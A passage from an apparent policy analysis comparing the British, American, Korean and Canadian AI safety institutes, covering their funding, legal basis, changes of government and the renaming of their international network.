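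The act allows but does not require the science minister to operate a safety institute and the government to fund it. Lee's government kept the institute and its name. It changed the surrounding policy more, promising to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and delaying fines under the act for at least a year after it took effect in January 2026. As in Britain, the new government had supported the work before it took office. The Korean case therefore shows that legislators can write an institute into law within weeks when both sides agree, but it does not show that the statute saved the institute.

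Canada offers a closer comparison to the change from Starmer to Burnham. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 without a statute and gave it C$50 million over five years. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, succeeded Trudeau in March 2025. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, but the institute continued and joined the British fund for research on keeping AI under human control.

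### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair. Members ran joint tests of, for example, whether models behave as safely in other languages as they do in English.

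In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety" and "institutes", so it no longer presents safety as the members' shared purpose. That probably made it easier for the American centre to stay, since its own government had dropped the word "safety" six months earlier. The network kept its members and its technical work.

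### Why the British institute is stronger

The most visible difference between the British and American institutes is money, and it predates both changes of government. Sunak gave the taskforce its £100 million before the American institute had opened. The larger budget let Britain hire more researchers, and their findings made later increases easier to justify. The difference also reflects Britain's system of government, in which a prime minister with a majority can quickly fund or close a new unit because no separate legislature has to agree.

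Technical reputation explains less by itself, since the American centre's experts are also highly regarded and the White House still removed their director.

Both institutes also have supporters in more than one party. The American centre's supporters in Congress do not run it, whereas in Britain a party that supported the institute took control of the government, its budget and its appointments. The best single explanation for why the two institutes diverged further after 2024 is therefore that Britain's new government was friendlier to its institute than America's was, though this does not explain why the British institute was already larger.

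The institute is also unusually useful to British governments. Most of the leading developers are American, and the institute's expert testers give a prime minister something to offer those developers and other countries. The US government has the NSA, export controls and direct access to the companies, so it depends less on its own centre. A later British government might value this influence even if it cared little about AI safety.

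But the same dependence on American models exposes the institute to decisions in Washington. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the institute began testing the latest models after work with developers and the US government. The Trump administration had already blocked access to two of Anthropic's models. It could probably make the institute's work much harder without any decision by a British minister, and a British statute could do little to prevent that.
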